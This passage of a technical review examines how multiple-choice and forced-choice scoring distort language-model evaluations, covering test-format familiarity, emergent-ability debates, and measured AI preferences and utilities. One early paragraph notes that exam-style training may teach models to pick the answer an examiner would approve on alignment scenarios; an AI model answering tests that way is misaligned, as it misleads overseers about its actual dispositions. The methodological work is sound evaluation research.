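Tice and colleagues included one billion tokens of multiple-choice questions in midtraining so that the models would be familiar with the test format. They cite *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2024), which shares two authors with the census experiment and compares 56 base models ranging from 70 million to 70 billion parameters. In that paper, "training on the test task" means training on material that resembles a benchmark's questions but does not include them.

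They fitted the models' accuracy A with the formula

A = α × max(0, log C − c) + θN + r

where C is the computation used in pretraining, c is the point on the log scale at which accuracy starts to exceed chance, and r is the accuracy of guessing. N is 1 for models trained after November 2023 and 0 for older ones, so θ is the average advantage of newer models at equal computation. It was about 7 points on MMLU and 19 on the mathematics problems of GSM8K.

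Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues then gave every model the same extra training. For MMLU, they used about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks. Afterwards, the newer models no longer had a significant advantage on either test. Fine-tuning only the older models recreated a difference of similar size, which supports the explanation that the newer models' advantage came from more training on similar questions.

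Part of the difference came from the lettered format. Newer models had no significant advantage on ARC, a set of school science questions, or HellaSwag, a test of common sense, when the researchers scored the full answer text. When they rewrote the same questions with lettered options, newer models had an advantage about as large as the one on MMLU. This advantage disappeared after the models trained on the MMLU practice questions, so the practice material needs to resemble the task but not the subject of the test.

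Training on exam questions can prepare models for a test of dispositions without teaching them the dispositions. Training on dilemmas with marked answers would change the dispositions being tested, whereas exam questions mainly teach a model to match a letter to an option. They might also teach it to look for the answer an examiner would approve, which in the alignment scenarios is usually the aligned one. The choice of practice material can matter in other ways too. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) reports that adjustments based on supervised fine-tuning are highly sensitive to the training data.

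The figures from Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues suggest that the alignment models needed the practice. The older models began to exceed chance on MMLU at around 10²² computing operations, or at 6 × 10²⁰ after training on 64,000 practice examples. Pretraining the alignment models took about 2.3 × 10²² operations, using the common estimate of six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens. That is only slightly above the threshold for models without practice, so without it their scores might have been close to 50% for reasons unrelated to alignment.

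### When learning the format looks like a disposition

Familiarity with a format is an example of what psychologists call task demands, which are difficulties in a test unrelated to the ability it is meant to measure. A child may fail a test of understanding because the instructions are confusing. In *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, Hu and Frank tested whether such demands hurt small models more than large ones, using 13 base models from five families with 1 to 70 billion parameters.

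The study compared an easier and a harder test of each of four abilities. For two kinds of reasoning, the easier test was a forced choice scored on the full answer text, and the harder test required the model to write the answer. For word prediction and grammar, the easier test used the model's probabilities directly. In the harder grammar test, the model was asked which of two sentences was more correct, and the probabilities of "1" and "2" were read. A scenario with lettered options is closest to this last method, so a forced choice can be a demanding test.

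The gap between the easier and harder methods tended to shrink as models grew. The interaction between size and method was significant for analogies (p = 0.009), grammar (p = 0.046) and word prediction (p = 0.005), but not for puzzles with a tempting wrong answer. The Pythia and OLMo models stayed close to 50% on the "1 or 2" grammar questions at every size tested, even though their sentence probabilities showed more grammatical knowledge.

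On the puzzles, larger models strongly preferred the tempting answer to the correct one, while small models slightly preferred the correct answer. But the small models gave much more probability to unusual answers that were neither. A score based on just two options would make the small models look more reflective than the larger ones, even though they had mostly failed to understand the puzzles.

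The same thing can happen when comparing dispositions. Tice and colleagues tested only one model size, but the guessing formula shows how results might vary with size if the disposition q stayed fixed and only comprehension improved.

| Invented model | Share of questions understood | Score if q = 10% | Score if q = 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion parameters | 5% | 48% | 52% |
| 7 billion | 30% | 38% | 62% |
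| 70 billion | 70% | 22% | 78% |
| 1 trillion | 100% | 10% | 90% |

In both the third and fourth columns, the larger models are only better at understanding the questions. This makes the family in the third column look better aligned as size increases, and the family in the fourth look more dangerous.

As in limit testing, asking each model what a misaligned AI would choose gives a rough estimate of comprehension. If a model understands a fraction u of the questions, picks the misaligned option on those, and guesses on the rest, it scores s = (1 + u) / 2, so u = 2s − 1. GPT-5.2 scored 99%, which gives u = 0.98. A small model that scored 60% would have u = 0.20. If it chose the misaligned option 45% of the time on the ordinary version, its rate on the questions it understands would be q = 25%.

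This correction assumes that the model understands the same questions under both instructions. It also magnifies errors when comprehension is low. With u = 0.20, an error of two points in the ordinary score changes q by ten points, and if s were 55% instead of 60%, q would be zero.

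## How multiple-choice scoring distorts scaling curves

The effect of a scoring rule on a trend with model size is easier to see in tests with an answer key than in preference tests. Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, called an ability emergent if small models lack it and large ones have it, so nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the small ones. In the best-known cases, accuracy stays near chance over a wide range of sizes and then climbs steeply. Safety researchers have worried that dangerous abilities could also appear without warning.

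### The mirage argument

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argue that the scoring rule may have produced the jumps. They start from the observation that a model's loss, the average negative log-probability it assigns to the correct next token, falls smoothly as models grow. Suppose the loss of a model with N parameters is

L(N) = (N/c)^α, with c positive and α negative

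The probability of getting one token right is then exp(−L(N)), and the probability of getting all k tokens of an answer right is roughly that number to the power k. If the single-token probability rises from 0.5 to 0.7 to 0.9 across three model sizes, the chance of a perfect five-token answer rises from 3% to 17% to 59%, which looks like a sudden jump. The expected number of wrong tokens falls steadily, from 2.5 to 1.5 to 0.5. The calculation assumes that token errors are independent, which the paper acknowledges is false.

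Schaeffer and colleagues tested OpenAI's GPT-3 models on multiplying two-digit numbers and adding four-digit numbers. When they kept the models' outputs but counted wrong tokens instead of perfect answers, the jump in performance became a smooth improvement. On a larger set of test problems, even the smallest models scored above chance. Their accuracy had looked like zero because the original tests had too few problems to detect it.

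The preferred-label rule can produce a sudden jump in a scaling curve because it gives no credit until the right option scores higher than every other. Multiplying probabilities can't explain such a jump, since a forced choice is scored only once per question. On BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks, over 92% of the hand-annotated claims of emergence involved either this rule or exact matching of the output. That share is meaningful because BIG-Bench also uses other rules, often scoring the same task in several ways, and most of its 39 preferred metrics showed no emergence.

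On some tasks, the scores of Google's LaMDA models jumped as the models grew when scored by the preferred-label rule. The jump disappeared when Schaeffer and colleagues instead used the Brier score, the squared error of the probabilities.

### From log-probability to right or wrong

A year later, the same three researchers and others asked why results on multiple-choice benchmarks are so hard to predict. Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, followed each question through the steps that turn a log-probability into a mark:

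log p(right) → p(right) → p(right) / Σ p(option) → 1 or 0

The third quantity is the familiar rescaled probability.

The study measured how closely the score for each question, at each step of the scoring, correlated with training compute across five families of base models and twelve benchmarks. On ARC Challenge, the harder part of the ARC science questions, about 90% of questions had a correlation above 0.75 when the score was the log-probability of the right answer. Converting the log-probability to a probability keeps the models in the same order, so it doesn't affect rank correlations. Rescaling the probability to the permitted answers cut the share to 40%. Turning the rescaled probability into a Brier score made little difference, but marking the answer right or wrong lowered the correlations again. The steps ranked in the same order in at least 82% of the combinations of benchmark,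 model family and summary statistic.

Most of the distortion on ARC Challenge therefore occurs before answers are marked right or wrong, and it comes from the probabilities of the wrong options. Suppose a model gives the right answer to a four-option question a probability of 0.4. The model is marked right if each wrong option has 0.2, but wrong if one of them has the remaining 0.6. The right answer needs a probability above 0.5 to guarantee a correct mark.

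Schaeffer and colleagues found that the probabilities of right and wrong options usually rise together as compute increases. But for a given probability of the right answer, the probability of the wrong ones can vary by many orders of magnitude, and these variations don't cancel out over a benchmark. A shift of probability from one wrong option to another matters only if one of them is nearly as probable as the right answer.

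### One question at five sizes

In the following hypothetical data, the probability of the correct answer rises steadily while the score stays at zero. The question has four options, including one tempting wrong answer.

| Model size | Log-probability, right answer | Probability, right answer | Probability, tempting answer | Probability on all four options | Rescaled probability, right answer | Mark |
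|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 million | −3.9 | 0.020 | 0.04 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0 |
| 1 billion | −3.1 | 0.045 | 0.09 | 0.18 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 10 billion | −2.3 | 0.100 | 0.18 | 0.32 | 0.31 | 0 |
| 100 billion | −1.5 | 0.225 | 0.27 | 0.525 | 0.43 | 0 |
| 1 trillion | −0.7 | 0.500 | 0.20 | 0.72 | 0.69 | 1 |

The log-probability of the right answer rises by 0.8 from each model to the next, so a straight line through the first four models would predict the fifth almost exactly. The multiple-choice score does not reflect this improvement until the right answer becomes more probable than the tempting wrong answer.

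But the log-probability of the right answer is also misleading. Between 100 million and 10 billion parameters, the right answer becomes five times as probable, yet its log-odds against the tempting wrong answer only rise from −0.69 to −0.59. Most of that increase in probability comes from the models learning to give one of the four options. A score can therefore be easy to predict from model size without being a good measure of what a model knows, so the 90% figure is not enough reason to drop the wrong options from the score.

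How abruptly a benchmark's accuracy rises with model size depends on how similar its questions are. Suppose the log-odds of the right answer against the most likely wrong answer are normally distributed across questions, and their average rises by 1 with each larger model.

| Average log-odds for the right answer | Accuracy, similar questions (standard deviation 0.5) | Accuracy, varied questions (standard deviation 2) |
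|---|---|---|
| −3 | 0% | 7% |
| −2 | 0% | 16% |
| −1 | 2% | 31% |
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 98% | 69% |
| 2 | 100% | 84% |

Both columns show the same steady improvement. On the similar questions, nearly all of the gain in accuracy occurs within two steps, because the correct answers become more probable than the alternatives at about the same model size. Narrow tasks should therefore show sharper jumps than broad exams.

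### Objections and replies

Some abrupt changes appear in continuous measures, so a scoring threshold cannot have caused them. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) accepts that a sudden jump in accuracy need not reflect a sudden change in the model, but reports that several continuous measures of small models, including word length and vocabulary, change abruptly and at the same time. This is evidence that sudden reorganisation happens, but not that it caused the jumps on BIG-Bench, which were found by comparing models of different sizes on particular tasks.

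Smooth averages can also mislead. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey of the debate, notes that training runs with different random seeds can split into two groups, as in one experiment where some copies of a small model relearned a multiple-choice task and others failed. The average across runs then rises gradually with model size, even though any single model may either have the ability or lack it.

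The mirage paper also claimed that better scoring makes progress predictable, but the 2024 results weaken that claim. The Brier score is continuous, yet on individual questions it correlated with compute much less than log-probability did, and in some cases hardly more than accuracy did. A continuous score can therefore remove a jump from a curve without making the next point easy to forecast. Schaeffer and colleagues also mention a competing claim by Du and others that task performance becomes predictable only after the training loss falls below a certain level.

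In reply to the broader objection, the 2023 paper says explicitly that language models may have emergent abilities, but it disputes the evidence for the cases already published. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theoretical work on deep learning, suggests that better evidence would include a jump that persists across metrics, prompts and subsets of questions, and a mechanism in the large model that differs in kind from the one in small models. By that standard, a smooth curve doesn't rule out emergence, since a model could change how it solves a task without a sudden change in its score.

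People also disagree about which quantity matters in practice. A company that needs correct sums cannot use an answer with even one wrong digit, so the sharp rise in perfect answers is real for that company. The mirage argument shows that this rise can occur without an equally sharp change in the model.

### The better format can depend on size

Scores on lettered questions may also jump because a model has learned the format. For *OLMES*, a proposed standard for testing language models, Gu, Tafjord and colleagues (2024) tested 15 base models of 1 to 70 billion parameters both with lettered options and by scoring the answer text. On ARC Challenge, the eight weakest models were near chance with letters but above chance with answer text. Among the stronger models, Llama 3 70B got 93.7% with letters and only 69.0% with answer text.

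The same change happens within a single training run. On MMLU, the 7-billion-parameter model OLMo-7B-0424 scored at chance with lettered options until it had trained on about 400 billion tokens, while its answer-text score was already informative. Later the letter score overtook the answer-text score, which levelled off. A Brier score computed from the letters would probably have been flat at first too, because a model that can't connect letters to options won't reliably favour the right letter. Continuous scoring can remove a jump caused by a threshold, but it can't remove a bend that appears because the format's task demands hide what the model knows, as they do in small models.

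The choice of format can change the size of an improvement, as published results for ARC Challenge show.

| Model | Answer text (Hugging Face leaderboard) | Lettered options (Meta) | Better of the two (OLMES) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 53.1% | 53.7% | 54.2% (text) |
| Llama 2 13B | 59.4% | 67.6% | 67.3% (letters) |
| Llama 3 8B | 60.2% | 78.6% | 79.3% (letters) |

Going from 7 to 13 billion parameters raises Llama 2's accuracy by 6.3 points under one format and 13.9 under the other. The gap between Llama 2 13B and Llama 3 8B is 0.8 or 11.0 points, depending on the format. The results in the first two columns used prompts with 25 worked examples, while the OLMES results used five, so small differences between columns may have causes other than the format.

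Gu and colleagues recommend scoring every model in both formats and keeping the better result. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), the report on a later family of open models, follows this rule. It is fairer to small models than using letters throughout, but it joins two different tests in a single curve, so some of the improvement around the crossover reflects growing skill at answering with letters. Picking the higher of two noisy scores also adds a small upward bias. For a model at chance in both formats, the bias would be about 0.7 points on the 1,172 ARC questions if the errors were independent.

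### Surface-form competition

One possible reason answer-text scores level off is surface-form competition. Holtzman, West and colleagues (2021) use this term in *Surface Form Competition* for cases where several wordings of the same answer, such as "computer" and "PC", share its probability but only one is among the options. Suppose a question asks where a person could take a soak, and a model gives "bathtub" a probability of 0.40, "whirlpool bath" 0.02 and "puddle" 0.03. If only the last two are options, "puddle" scores higher, even though the model gave the two kinds of bath a total probability of 0.42.

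*Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* (2023) measures the total amount of competition as

Σ [P(all wordings of option i) − P(option i as written)]

where the sum runs over the options. The paper also points out when competition cannot matter. If the probability of everything outside the options is smaller than the gap between the two most probable options, then returning the lost probability couldn't change which one wins. In the bath example, at least 0.40 lies outside the options shown and the gap is 0.01, so the choice is unsafe. With lettered options and a label mass of 0.99, any gap above 0.01 is enough.

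Holtzman and colleagues correct for competition with a version of the subtraction described earlier for full-text scoring. They subtract the answer's log-probability in a neutral context for the same kind of task. In the OLMES experiments, subtracting the answer's log-probability after the bare word "Answer:" was the best of four methods for all 15 models on OpenBookQA, a science benchmark with unusually worded options. On HellaSwag, dividing the log-probability by the answer's number of characters was best for all 15. The right correction therefore depends on the benchmark, and choosing it is another decision that can change a scaling curve.

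### A curve with a chance floor

If floors and ceilings bend every accuracy curve, an analyst can include the bend in the model of the data. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, a master's thesis at Oxford, does this for 4,395 open models on 19 tasks from BIG-Bench Hard. The scores come from a public leaderboard that takes the most probable letter as the answer. For a model with n parameters, the expected score on a task is

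score = c + (1 − c) / (1 + exp(−a(log n − b)))

Here c is the score from guessing, which is one divided by the number of options. The log model size at which the score is halfway between c and perfect is b, and the parameter a sets how steeply the score rises around that point. Psychologists use the same curve for exam questions, with a person's ability in place of log n.

Turning the formula around gives a scale without a floor or ceiling:

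log[(score − c) / (1 − score)]

On a two-option task, raising accuracy from 55% to 60% or from 90% to 95% adds 0.81 on this scale, while raising it from 75% to 80% adds only 0.41. The formula is undefined for scores at or below chance, so it can't rank models that are all guessing.

Model size alone explains these scores poorly. It accounted for 52% of the variation on a task about humorous misspellings of names, but only 12% on a logic puzzle about liars. Kearns therefore splits each ability into a part predicted by model size (log n) and a remainder that differs between models of the same size. Each task score depends on five such abilities and a task-specific error.

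In a conventional analysis, which ignores model size and assumes linear relationships, one dominant factor explained 72% of the variation that the tasks shared. Kearns suspected that such a factor mostly stands in for size. When the analysis included a size term and a curve that allows for floors and ceilings, the three largest factors explained 41%, 36% and 14%. The curve without the size term gave almost the same split, 41%, 37% and 14%, so allowing for floors and ceilings seems to account for most of the change. An analyst who skips that step may find a single general ability that is partly an artifact of the scoring scale. Even with the size term included, all three factors still correlated moderately with size.

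Kearns fitted the model without one task, then used the lowest 80% of scores on that task to predict the highest 20%. The mean squared error was 1.16, compared with 1.47 for an existing method and 3.56 for size alone. The improvement over the existing method was not statistically significant (p = 0.64).

### Comparing models on questions they all solve

No rescaling can separate models that answer every question correctly. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) tries to separate them by comparing how they reached their answers. The researchers took questions that the three best models of one half-year had all solved, and collected correct solutions from models released in the next half-year. A judge model compared these solutions in pairs with those of older models. The researchers used its verdicts to estimate each new model's ability on harder questions that the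 judge had not seen.

Across 16 models and four subjects, the predictions had a mean squared error of 0.26, compared with 1.37 for a baseline that gave every new model the average ability of the older ones. This is a weak baseline, but other methods, including statistics on length and style, were not significantly better than it. Within individual subjects, the pairwise comparison was significantly better only in coding and cybersecurity.

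The judge also failed badly once, in early 2025, when reasoning models first appeared among the test models. It greatly underestimated their ability in mathematics, with an error of 6.20 for the reasoning models and 0.24 for the others. Hiding the written reasoning roughly halved the error, but the reduction wasn't significant. A method calibrated on older models can therefore miss the kind of advance testers most want to detect.

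The study did not use log-probabilities, which could similarly reveal differences between models that both choose the right letter. One model may give that letter log-odds of 3 and the other 9. But the second model may only be sharper, meaning that it gives more extreme probabilities on everything, so a tester would have to show that the difference predicts success on harder questions.

### Preferences have no right answer

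If preference for one option grows steadily with model size, recording only which option each model prefers will show no change until that option overtakes the other, while the log-odds between the two will show the whole change. Using the log-probability of one option alone would be a mistake, because it can rise when larger models simply give one of the permitted answers more often.

Testers can use accuracy to choose the better format for an exam, but they have no equivalent measure for a preference test. Choosing the format that produces the most extreme answers could mean choosing the one with the strongest bias toward particular answer letters. Testers can instead ask easy factual questions in the preference test's format to check whether each model can handle it.

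Preference tests also need a different treatment of the chance floor. On a two-option exam, 50% is close to the lowest score a model should get. On a preference test, it is the middle of the scale, and a score of 20% is as informative as one of 80%. The guessing term c should therefore be zero for preference tests, which leaves ordinary log-odds. But a chance-level score remains ambiguous however it is transformed.

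When scores reach the ceiling, a tester can make the choices in a preference test closer without writing new questions, which an exam would require. If every model prefers a $200 flight to a $350 one, the tester can raise the cheaper fare step by step to find the price at which each model switches.

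## Do preferences become more coherent with model size?

Researchers can place two flights on one scale of value by finding the fare at which a model switches between them. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) tried to place 500 possible outcomes on one scale, including receiving a kayak, a 10% fall in global poverty and an asteroid strike that devastates the Earth. They concluded that more capable models have more coherent values. Critics replied that the test may simply work better on more capable models.

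### From choices to a scale of value

Mazeika and colleagues labeled two outcomes A and B in each prompt, asked the model which state of the world it would prefer, and told it to reply with only a letter. They sampled these choices rather than reading log-probabilities. In most experiments they ran each prompt ten times at temperature 1.0, swapped the outcomes, and combined the counts from both orders. Ten answers are too few to measure precisely how firm a strong preference is. Log-probabilities would remove this sampling error, but not the model's bias toward one letter.

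The researchers then fitted a Thurstonian model to the choices. It gives each outcome a utility, a number for how much the chooser values it, and lets that number vary from one choice to the next along a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ. The chooser picks whichever outcome has the higher utility at that moment, so

P(x over y) = Φ( (μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²) )

If the means are 1.0 and 0.4, the model picks x 80% of the time when both standard deviations are 0.5, and 66% of the time when both are 1.0. When the formula fits well, a single ranking plus noise accounts for the choices.

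The main text describes 23 models, and an appendix lists 33 for most experiments, from Qwen2.5 with 0.5 billion parameters to Llama 3.1 with 405 billion. More capable models were more confident, meaning that they chose the same outcome more consistently across repeats and option orders. They also had fewer cycles, in which a model prefers x to y, y to z, and z to x, and the rate fell below 1% in the largest models. Their fitted utilities predicted choices on new pairs more accurately.

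The low cycle rate is good evidence that the largest models' choices follow an ordering, because random choices would produce cycles in 25% of triples. The ordering also carried over to questions without lettered options, such as which painting to save from a museum fire. On these questions, the largest models named their highest-utility option more than 60% of the time, compared with 36.6% for Llama 3.1 8B. But transitivity alone does not establish that the ranking reflects values, because any consistent rule produces few cycles. A model that always picked the outcome with the shorter description would have almost none.

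### One ranking with different amounts of noise

The trend is harder to interpret than the results for the largest models. Small models may have preferences that the test fails to detect, because they misread outcomes or answer with a favourite letter. Suppose several models share exactly the same ranking. On some pairs each model follows the ranking, and on the rest it gives one letter in both orders, which averages to 0.5. If c is the average probability that a choice follows the ranking, the probability of a cycle is

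c²(1 − c) + (1 − c)²c = c(1 − c)

The two terms are the two directions in which a cycle can run.

| Pairs decided by the letter alone | Average confidence | Accuracy of the true ranking | Probability of a cycle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 50% | 50% | 25% |
| 80% | 60% | 60% | 24% |
| 40% | 80% | 80% | 16% |
| 10% | 95% | 95% | 4.8% |
| 1% | 99.5% | 99.5% | 0.5% |

All three published trends appear in this table even though the ranking never changes. A fall in letter bias or confusion would produce all of them, so they are not independent pieces of evidence that values emerge.

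Mazeika and colleagues plotted these measures against accuracy on MMLU, which adds to the problem because MMLU questions also have lettered options. A model that struggles to match letters to options may do badly on both tests for that reason alone. The rankings remained highly correlated after translation, typing errors and new labels such as Red and Blue, but these checks used GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, so they provide no evidence about the weakest models.

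### Do order effects express indifference?

Mazeika and colleagues answer the concern about letter bias in an appendix. They argue that a model forced to choose between options when it has no preference may always pick A or always pick B to express indifference, so averaging the two orders correctly records 50% for each option.

In the main example, GPT-4o chooses between a car and a sum of money. It takes the car over $1,000 and the money over the car at $10,000, regardless of which option is listed first. At $3,000, it answers A in both orders. A model can therefore have a letter bias on one question and sensible preferences on others.

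It does not establish indifference at $3,000. Suppose that, in log-odds, GPT-4o has a bias of 5 towards A and a preference for the money of −8, 2 and 8 at the three amounts. The following hypothetical results add the bias when the money is A and subtract it when the money is B.

| Amount | Preference for the money | Log-odds, money as A | Log-odds, money as B | Choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | −8 | −3 | −13 | Car both times |
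| $3,000 | 2 | 7 | −3 | A both times |
| $10,000 | 8 | 13 | 3 | Money both times |

The choices match GPT-4o's at every amount, yet this model has a clear preference for the $3,000, equivalent to a probability of 0.88. The sampled letters can't distinguish the two explanations, but log-probabilities could, by separating preference from letter bias.

The appendix also reports that averaging over both orders improves the utility model's fit for a wide range of language models, and calls this strong evidence for the indifference account. But averaging removes much of any letter bias, whatever its cause, so the fit should improve under either explanation.

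Accepting the reply would also weaken one of the paper's conclusions. In decision theory, preferences are complete if, for every pair of options, the chooser prefers one or is indifferent between them. Mazeika and colleagues treat rising confidence as a sign that preferences are becoming more complete. But if a small model's repeated A's reflect indifference, its preferences are already complete and include many ties.

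### Utilities in the activations

The second reply uses the models' activations, the internal numbers they compute while processing text. Mazeika and colleagues trained linear probes, which are weighted sums of activations, to predict the mean and variance of each outcome's utility. The predicted utilities accounted for the models' choices more accurately in larger models, approaching the accuracy of utilities fitted directly to the choices.

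This is evidence that large models contain information about the ranking in their activations, but it does not rule out a ranking in small models that is harder to detect. The probes are trained and tested on the same choices that, according to the objection, are noisy. Even a probe that recovered the true ranking perfectly would score only 60% on the second model in the first invented table, compared with 99.5% on the last. Larger models also have more activations for a probe to combine and usually more layers, and the reported accuracy comes from the best layer.

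A stronger test would compare utility probes with probes for a neutral property, such as the amount of money an outcome mentions. If both improve equally with model size, the likely cause is that larger models represent text better in general. Researchers could also train probes on a small model's activations to predict a large model's utilities. Accurate predictions would suggest that the small model represents the relevant differences but does not express them in its choices, though they would not prove that the small model values the outcomes as the large one does.

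### An option to have no preference

Even a large model's ranking can depend on whether it is forced to choose. Mazeika and colleagues calculated from the fitted utilities that GPT-4o would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, suspected this result came from the lack of a neutral answer. They compared every pair of the same 11 countries in both orders, using GPT-4o at temperature 1.0. GPT-4o again favoured some countries on a four-point scale without a midpoint, but it selected "No preference" every time on a five-point scale.

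Khan and colleagues note that they averaged ratings, whereas the original study derived exchange rates from utility curves, so the two studies don't measure exactly the same thing. Uniformly neutral ratings also can't distinguish between two explanations. One is that GPT-4o had no preference and the forced scale picked up weak associations. The other is that the model had learned to say that all lives are equal but still leaned one way when forced to choose.

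The result does show that the forced-choice ranking fails to predict GPT-4o's answers when the model is allowed to decline to rank. In the rest of the paper, five models were similarly sensitive on survey questions. Reversing the response scale, or asking for a number instead of the answer's text, often moved ratings on a 0-to-1 scale by more than 0.114, the standard deviation between countries in the human data.

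### Exchange rates and deployment context

Exchange rates exaggerate small differences in utility. The original study fitted a curve to the utility of N units of each good:

U(N) = a × ln N + b

If two countries have the same a, one life in the first is worth exp((b₁ − b₂)/a) lives in the second. With the invented values a = 0.2 and σ = 1 for every outcome, a ten-to-one rate requires a utility difference of only 0.46. At equal numbers of lives, the model would then favour the first country 63% of the time. A large exchange rate is therefore compatible with a weak preference, and perhaps with choosing a neutral answer when one is available.

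Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (*LLMs Contain Multitudes*, 2026) tested how much such rates depend on the model's task. They presented the same choices either with no context or as part of writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script. Five models, from Llama 3.1 8B to Claude Sonnet 4.6, made more than 1.2 million choices. Most experiments let the models reason in up to 768 tokens before choosing, but the main patterns also appeared when the models had to answer with a single token.

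Across 50 outcomes, the broad ordering of categories held when the context changed, but rankings within a category varied substantially. The median change in exchange rates was a factor of 2.47, enough to turn a rate of ten to one into about four to one or 25 to one. The range of outcomes helps to reconcile these findings with the high correlations in the original robustness checks, since a list that contains both a kayak and an asteroid strike can keep a high overall correlation while many close comparisons reverse.

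In a second experiment, the models compared 15 countries on questions such as which has better "vibes" or a higher life expectancy. Context significantly changed the answers in 37% of 300 tests, including 33 of 60 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 15 of 60 for Llama 3.1 8B. This suggests that more capable models adapt more to context, but the difference could also come from noise, which makes real changes harder to detect in less consistent models. The trend is also tentative because the experiment included only five models.

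A model whose choices change with context may still have preferences. When writing a school essay, it may pick the country that suits the essay, as a human writer would. But a ranking measured without context covers only one condition, which matters to anyone using the utilities to predict behaviour. Trhlik and colleagues found that the neutral prompt shifted all five models towards the Global North, a group of mostly richer countries, relative to each model's own average across contexts.

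### One ordering or several

A Thurstonian model treats inconsistent choices as noise around a single ranking. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (Chawla, Thompson and Young, 2026) proposes that a language model may instead switch between several internally consistent rankings. Combining these rankings can produce cyclic preferences, just as majority voting can when every voter's ranking is consistent.

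The study collected repeated choices from seven open models on four sets of 50 items, using random identifiers, four prompt wordings and both orders. It tested for strong stochastic transitivity, which requires that if a model usually picks x over y and y over z, it picks x over z at least as often as it makes either of those choices. In nearly every case, the models violated this condition more than a single noisy ranking could explain, and violations remained when the wording and order stayed fixed.

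The test assumes that every item has the same kind of noise, but the formula in *Utility Engineering* allows a different σ for each outcome. Suppose x, y and z have means of 1, 0.5 and 0, and standard deviations of 0.1, 0.1 and 3. The model then picks x over y almost every time but x over z only 63% of the time. That violates the condition even though the ranking never changes. Stable majority cycles are stronger evidence, because no choice of σ can produce them. In one example, GPT-OSS 20B chose to sacrifice a male athlete over a male executive, and the executive over an old woman, but strongly chose to sacrifice the old woman over the athlete.

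Chawla and colleagues then estimated how many rankings each model used. Their effective count is 1 when one ranking has all the weight and 2 when two rankings share it equally.

| Model | Moral dilemmas | City populations |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3 7B | 2.43 | 4.86 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1.93 | 1.00 |
| DeepSeek-R1 14B | 4.89 | 2.99 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 2.81 | 3.03 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 3.86 | 2.18 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 1.00 | 1.00 |
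| Qwen 3.6 35B | 2.85 | 1.11 |

The moral figure for Qwen 2.5 14B comes from a fit that did not converge properly, and the method becomes less reliable when there are about five rankings. OLMo's count of 4.86 rankings for cities can't reflect plural values, because cities have only one correct order by population. It more likely reflects incomplete knowledge or several rules of thumb, and the same could be true of some moral choices. The number of rankings also depends on more than model size, since Gemma 4 31B used one ranking for moral dilemmas but an estimated 3.12 for jokes.

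### Choices followed by work

Choosing between a kayak and a fall in poverty has no consequences for the model. In *AI Revealed Preferences* (Wang, Lobanova and colleagues, 2026), 20 models had to carry out the task they chose. One set of choices used Quora-style questions, and another used professional tasks from the GDPval benchmark, with replies cut off after 300 tokens. The study measured capability with a composite index, and its capability correlations also held with six other indices, so they don't depend on MMLU.

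On the Quora-style questions, cycles became less common as capability rose (r = −0.67). Excluding models with a strong position bias comes close to directly testing the objection to *Utility Engineering*. The correlation among the remaining 14 models was −0.60 (p = 0.02), though the rank correlation was only −0.43 (p = 0.13). On GDPval, the correlation among the 13 remaining models was −0.25 (p = 0.42). Position bias may therefore explain much of the GDPval trend but probably not all of the trend on the Quora-style questions. Excluding biased models also removes many weak ones, and a narrower range of capability would weaken the correlation even if the trend were real.

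Wang and colleagues prefer the full results because a model's choices are incoherent whether its cycles come from position bias or from unstable values. That is reasonable for predicting choices, but it does not help establish that values themselves emerge with capability, because the dispute is about what causes the cycles.

Their measure of preference strength is more credible because they estimated it after allowing for position bias. It rose with capability on both the questions (r = 0.51) and the GDPval tasks (r = 0.55). The correction addresses letter and position bias, but a model that misunderstands the options would still appear to have weak preferences.

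### Utilities as incentives

If a utility measures something that motivates a model, the model might work harder for an outcome it ranks highly. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested this with seven models. The fitted utilities predicted 94.4% of choices on new pairs. The researchers then asked each model to write essays, translations, grant abstracts and technical incident reports, and told it that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if its work won a competition.

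Judge models compared work done for a high-ranked outcome with work done for a low-ranked one, without seeing the outcomes. Work for the high-ranked outcome won 51.2% of the comparisons that had a winner (95% interval 48.7% to 53.6%), and it had no significant advantage in any of the 28 combinations of model and task. A lack of room for improvement can't explain this result. Direct instructions to make an effort improved the work in 25 of the 28 combinations, and work done under those instructions won 76.8% of comparisons overall.

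The models did respond to some consequences. Work for a harmful cause won only 40.5% of comparisons against work with no sponsor. But three of the four groups of outcomes concerned lives saved, so even a low-ranked outcome was usually a good cause. A model that tries equally hard for any acceptable cause would produce the same null result while still preferring some causes to others. The models might also have doubted that the sponsor existed. The experiment therefore gives strong evidence against using these utilities to predict effort, but weaker evidence that they do not measure preferences at all.

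### Economic axioms on token probabilities

Of the studies in this dispute, Buchanan and Foster's comes closest to a forced-choice log-probability test. They read the logits of the answer labels for open models and sampled choices from closed models. Each option was an investment with a stated return and risk. The models' choices were almost perfectly transitive, and they almost always favored an investment with a higher return and lower risk. Preferences also changed smoothly with return and risk.

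The weakest results came from two tests of presentation. One offered the same investment under both letters. The score for this test is

2 / (1 + exp(|z|))

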